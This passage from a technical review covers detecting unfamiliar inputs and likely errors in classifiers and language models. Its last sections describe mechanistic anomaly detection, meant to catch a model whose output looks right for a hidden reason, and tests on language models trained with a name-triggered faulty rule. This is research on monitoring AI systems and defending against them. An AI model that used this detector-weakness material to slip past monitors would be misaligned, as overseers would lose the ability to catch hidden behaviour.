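| Score | Ink, similar colour | Ink, other colours | Charts, similar colours | Charts, other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
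| Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.7 | 70.1 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| MSP | 69.8 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 |

Most detectors found artefacts more easily when the artefacts looked like the lesions. For artefacts in colours unlike the lesions', AUROC averaged over ink and charts was 7.1 points lower for scores based on the network's internal features and 1.5 points lower for scores based on its confidence. The paper's title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

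A test on chest X-rays supports the idea that the effect depends on what the network has learned to look at. Anthony and colleagues pasted small squares onto the images. When the network had trained on ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect.

They suggest that distance scores degrade more because colour changes tend to move the features in directions where the training features vary widely, and the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several distance scores, but not all.

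The evidence on ink is weaker than it looks in the table. Only 22 photographs contained ink of a similar colour, while more than 2,300 contained ink of other colours. The charts provide about 950 similar images and 1,200 others, but the gap for the Mahalanobis score there is only 1.3 points. Anthony and colleagues also chose each detector's best settings separately for each kind of artefact. In one comparison, using a different network layer made the effect disappear.

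Purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 points compared with ordinary photographs, and black ink lowered it by nine. But nine points is a net loss of only nine correct labels per hundred photographs, so black ink probably leaves most lesions readable. The benchmark counts every photograph with ink as a case to detect, whether the ink hides the lesion or runs along the edge of the picture. It therefore can't measure how well a detector picks out the photographs that no classifier should label.

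The mismatch between detecting novelty and detecting errors also appears with medical images. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that feature-based scores were better than confidence-based ones at detecting novelty but worse at detecting errors.

Defenders of failure detection can reply that correctness is measurable. A hospital can compare each label with a later biopsy, but a biopsy can't show whether a correct label was trustworthy. This is a strong practical argument, but readability can be measured too. The hospital could ask two dermatologists who haven't seen the classifier's answer whether each photograph is good enough for a diagnosis. This would take specialists' time, and they would probably disagree about partly covered lesions. For fully covered ones, their answers would give a detector of unreadable images a target that doesn't depend on which guesses turned out to be right.

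### Correct labels from unreliable cues

A classifier can also be right because of a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. Suppose the doctors at a clinic draw ink around lesions they already suspect, marking 90 of 100 malignant lesions and 20 of 900 benign ones. A classifier that has learned to call a lesion malignant if it is marked and benign otherwise labels 970 of the 1,000 correctly. At another clinic with the same mix of lesions, nurses mark every lesion before photographing it, so the classifier calls all 1,000 malignant and gets only 100 right.

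Failure detection would treat the 970 correct labels at the first clinic as harmless, and in a narrow sense they are, because nobody receives a wrong diagnosis from them. But the classifier is only reproducing the doctors' suspicions, and it misses exactly the ten cancers that the doctors missed. The second clinic also cannot foresee problems from the classifier's accuracy at the first.

An owner who suspects that the classifier relies on ink can test this by photographing the same lesions with and without it. If the label changes, the classifier is using the ink, and failure detection can count its errors on the altered photographs like any others. But the owner has to think of the ink first, because the classifier would score 97% on ordinary test data from the first clinic. Anthony and colleagues avoided the shortcut by training on photographs without ink, which a developer can do only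 for artefacts that someone has identified.

### Rare but serious errors

Severity is easier to handle than luck or shortcuts, because the owner can include it in the loss. Suppose one classifier makes 20 errors on 1,000 patients, all of them unnecessary biopsies, and another makes ten, all of them missed melanomas. The second classifier makes fewer errors, but if a missed melanoma counts 50 times as much as an unnecessary biopsy, the weighted totals are 20 and 500, and the first classifier is better. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor and Franc and colleagues' rule for deferring can both use a loss of this kind.

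Weighting errors by severity also helps with unreadable photographs. If 98% of covered lesions were benign, the answer "benign" would have only a 2% chance of being wrong, and an owner with a 5% threshold would accept it even though the photograph shows only ink. If a missed melanoma counts ten times as much as an ordinary error, the expected loss is 0.2, four times the 0.05 loss assigned to a second look, so the system should defer.

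However, weighting rare errors doesn't make them more common, so an increase can still take a long time to detect. Suppose missed melanomas rise from 2 to 10 per 1,000 patients. An exact binomial test, run once with a 5% false alarm rate, needs about 170 patients with known outcomes for an even chance of detecting the rise. For a 95% chance it needs about 900, and by then the classifier will have missed about nine melanomas. A low error rate on a few hundred unfamiliar cases is therefore weak evidence that the shift is harmless when each error could be fatal.

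### Questions and summaries

When a model answers in text, several answers can be correct, so even the number of errors is uncertain. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied when a language model should decline to answer. Their model answered each question by selecting part of a given passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other collections, such as trivia or news.

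The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly. On four of the five other collections it was right 40% to 48% of the time, and on the fifth, 18%. A detector that rejected every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers. When MSP, here the probability of the chosen answer, was about 60%, the model was right on about 80% of SQuAD questions but only 45% of unfamiliar ones, so a single threshold let through too many errors on unfamiliar questions.

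Kamath and colleagues then trained a small second model to predict errors from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. They included 1,600 examples from one unfamiliar collection in its training data and tested it on a different one. The table gives the share of questions each system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers correct.

| Confidence score | Questions answered (%) |
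|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2 |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and one other collection | 56.1 |
| Perfect ranking of right and wrong answers | 74.9 |

Kamath and colleagues also read samples of the error predictor's worst mistakes. Among trivia questions that the system answered confidently and the benchmark marked wrong, 62% of the answers were valid alternatives or differed from the reference only in where the stretch of text began or ended. Among questions that require combining several facts, they sampled those that the system declined although its answer matched the reference. In 65% of these, only one stretch of the passage could plausibly have been the answer, so the model had probably guessed, and they consider its low confidence justified. These questions resemble the covered lesions, because the benchmark penalised the detector for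 rejecting answers that were probably right by luck.

A person can rate the quality of text a model generates instead of marking it right or wrong. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, did this for a model they had trained to summarise BBC news articles. Given CNN articles, the model sometimes wrote only "All images are copyrighted". The researchers tested perplexity, which is high when the model gives low probability to the words it produces, and a score that measures how much further the model's features lie from those of its training texts than from those of a broad collection of web text.

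The distance score recognised unfamiliar texts much better than perplexity did, with an AUROC of 95.8% against 42.4% for CNN and Daily Mail articles. Ren and colleagues then asked people to rate 400 summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with the scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Score | BBC articles only | BBC, other news, online stories and chats |
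|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, combined by rank | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance was almost useless for telling good summaries of BBC articles from bad ones. It did better on the mixture because it could pick out the kinds of text the model summarised badly. For a translation model, distance predicted quality less well than perplexity even on the mixture, with a τ of 0.195 against 0.286, and combining the two raised τ to 0.361. Legal documents were a harmless change of topic for the translation model, which translated them well. The scores ranked them as no more unfamiliar than ordinary text, probably because they shared many words with the training data.

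### Flagging an unusual process

A detector could instead examine how the model reached its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by Paul Christiano, proposes this using the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Usually it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake, the model may correctly predict the same picture for a different reason, so checking predictions against the camera images would not reveal the theft.

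Mechanistic anomaly detection would work as follows:

1. Collect trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is known to have an acceptable cause.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal computation, for why it behaves as it does on those inputs.
3. For a new input $x^*$, take the model's output $f(x^*)$ and its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$ on the trusted inputs.
4. Measure how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ the same explanation accounts for, and raise an alarm if much of it remains unexplained.

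This differs from novelty detection because the model may process an unusual input in the usual way. If a network recognises a pencil drawing of a cat by the same features as a photograph, the drawing should not be flagged. It also differs from failure detection, because a correct answer can trigger the alarm. For example, a network may correctly detect a square only because four unrelated lines happen to form one. Similarly, a language model's answers to a question and its rephrasing may agree only by coincidence.

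The method depends on which inputs are trusted. At the clinic where doctors mark suspicious lesions, ink is the classifier's usual reason for answering "malignant". If the trusted set consists of photographs from that clinic, an answer based on ink will look normal and won't be flagged. The developer would have to collect photographs of unmarked lesions, which again requires having noticed that the classifier relies on ink.

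The proposal is also incomplete. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it has no adequate definition of an explanation and that finding explanations for large models may be impossible. Even a perfect detector of unusual processes would not determine whether a particular process is dangerous. In an introduction to an interview with Mark Xu, who works on the method at the centre, Filan (2023) lists relating these anomalies to bad behaviour among the method's core problems.

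### Experiments with quirky language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simpler detectors on models they had trained to answer in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when a question included a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it included a name from another group, such as Bob. The faulty rule still gives the right answer to some questions. The topics included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

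The detectors were given only easy questions with four Alice-like names. The test used the hardest questions and 12 new names from each group, and the detectors had to rank Bob-like questions as more anomalous than Alice-like ones. The table gives average AUROCs in percent for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Local outlier factor measures how isolated an input is compared with its neighbours. Attribution estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the choice between "yes" and "no".

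| Detector | Model | All questions | Faulty rule gives the right answer | Faulty rule gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Mistral | 81.6 | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | Mistral | 84.6 | 84.1 | 80.7 |
| Local outlier factor on attributions | Mistral | 85.0 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Llama | 74.1 | 75.0 | 71.2 |
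| Local outlier factor on activations | Llama | 76.2 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Local outlier factor on attributions | Llama | 73.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |

The detectors picked out Bob-like questions about as well when the faulty rule gave the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. A failure detector should not flag those correct answers. But flagging them makes sense if the concern is later questions, because the same rule may fail there.

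The detectors may have been reacting to the names rather than to the faulty rule. The original data had only one name of each kind, so activation-based detectors could succeed by recognising that a prompt didn't contain "Alice", as a simple text search could. After Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder or no easier on every topic except one. On modular addition, Mistral's answers barely differed between the two groups of names, yet the detectors still separated the groups well.

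The test also shows how these detectors respond to harmless change, because the Alice-like questions are unfamiliar too. They are harder than the trusted ones and contain new names, but the model is still supposed to answer them correctly. The detectors separated them well from Bob-like questions on arithmetic, with average AUROCs between 86% and 97%, but results on other topics varied widely. For city populations, the average was 90.9% on Mistral and 49.4% on Llama. For sentiment, it was near 50% on both, even though the models had learned to answer differently for the two groups.

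The correct answer was "true" for almost every trusted example of the science questions and "false" for almost every test example. The AUROC on Mistral averaged 52.4%, although the activations for the two groups were quite distinct. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the change in the balance of answers may be responsible. If so, a harmless change in what people ask can hide a change in how the model answers. But the balance also reversed for city populations, and detection on Mistral worked well there, so such a change doesn't always have this effect.

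An AUROC of 82% is too low for an alarm on single answers. If the scores followed two normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of normal answers would catch about 36% of the anomalous ones, and at Llama's AUROC of 74% it would catch about 23%. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test questions did better, reaching 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports experiments by Johnston and Chakraborty in which testing whole batches likewise worked better than testing inputs one at a time. None of the mechanistic methods it covers consistently beat simpler detectors that use only activations.
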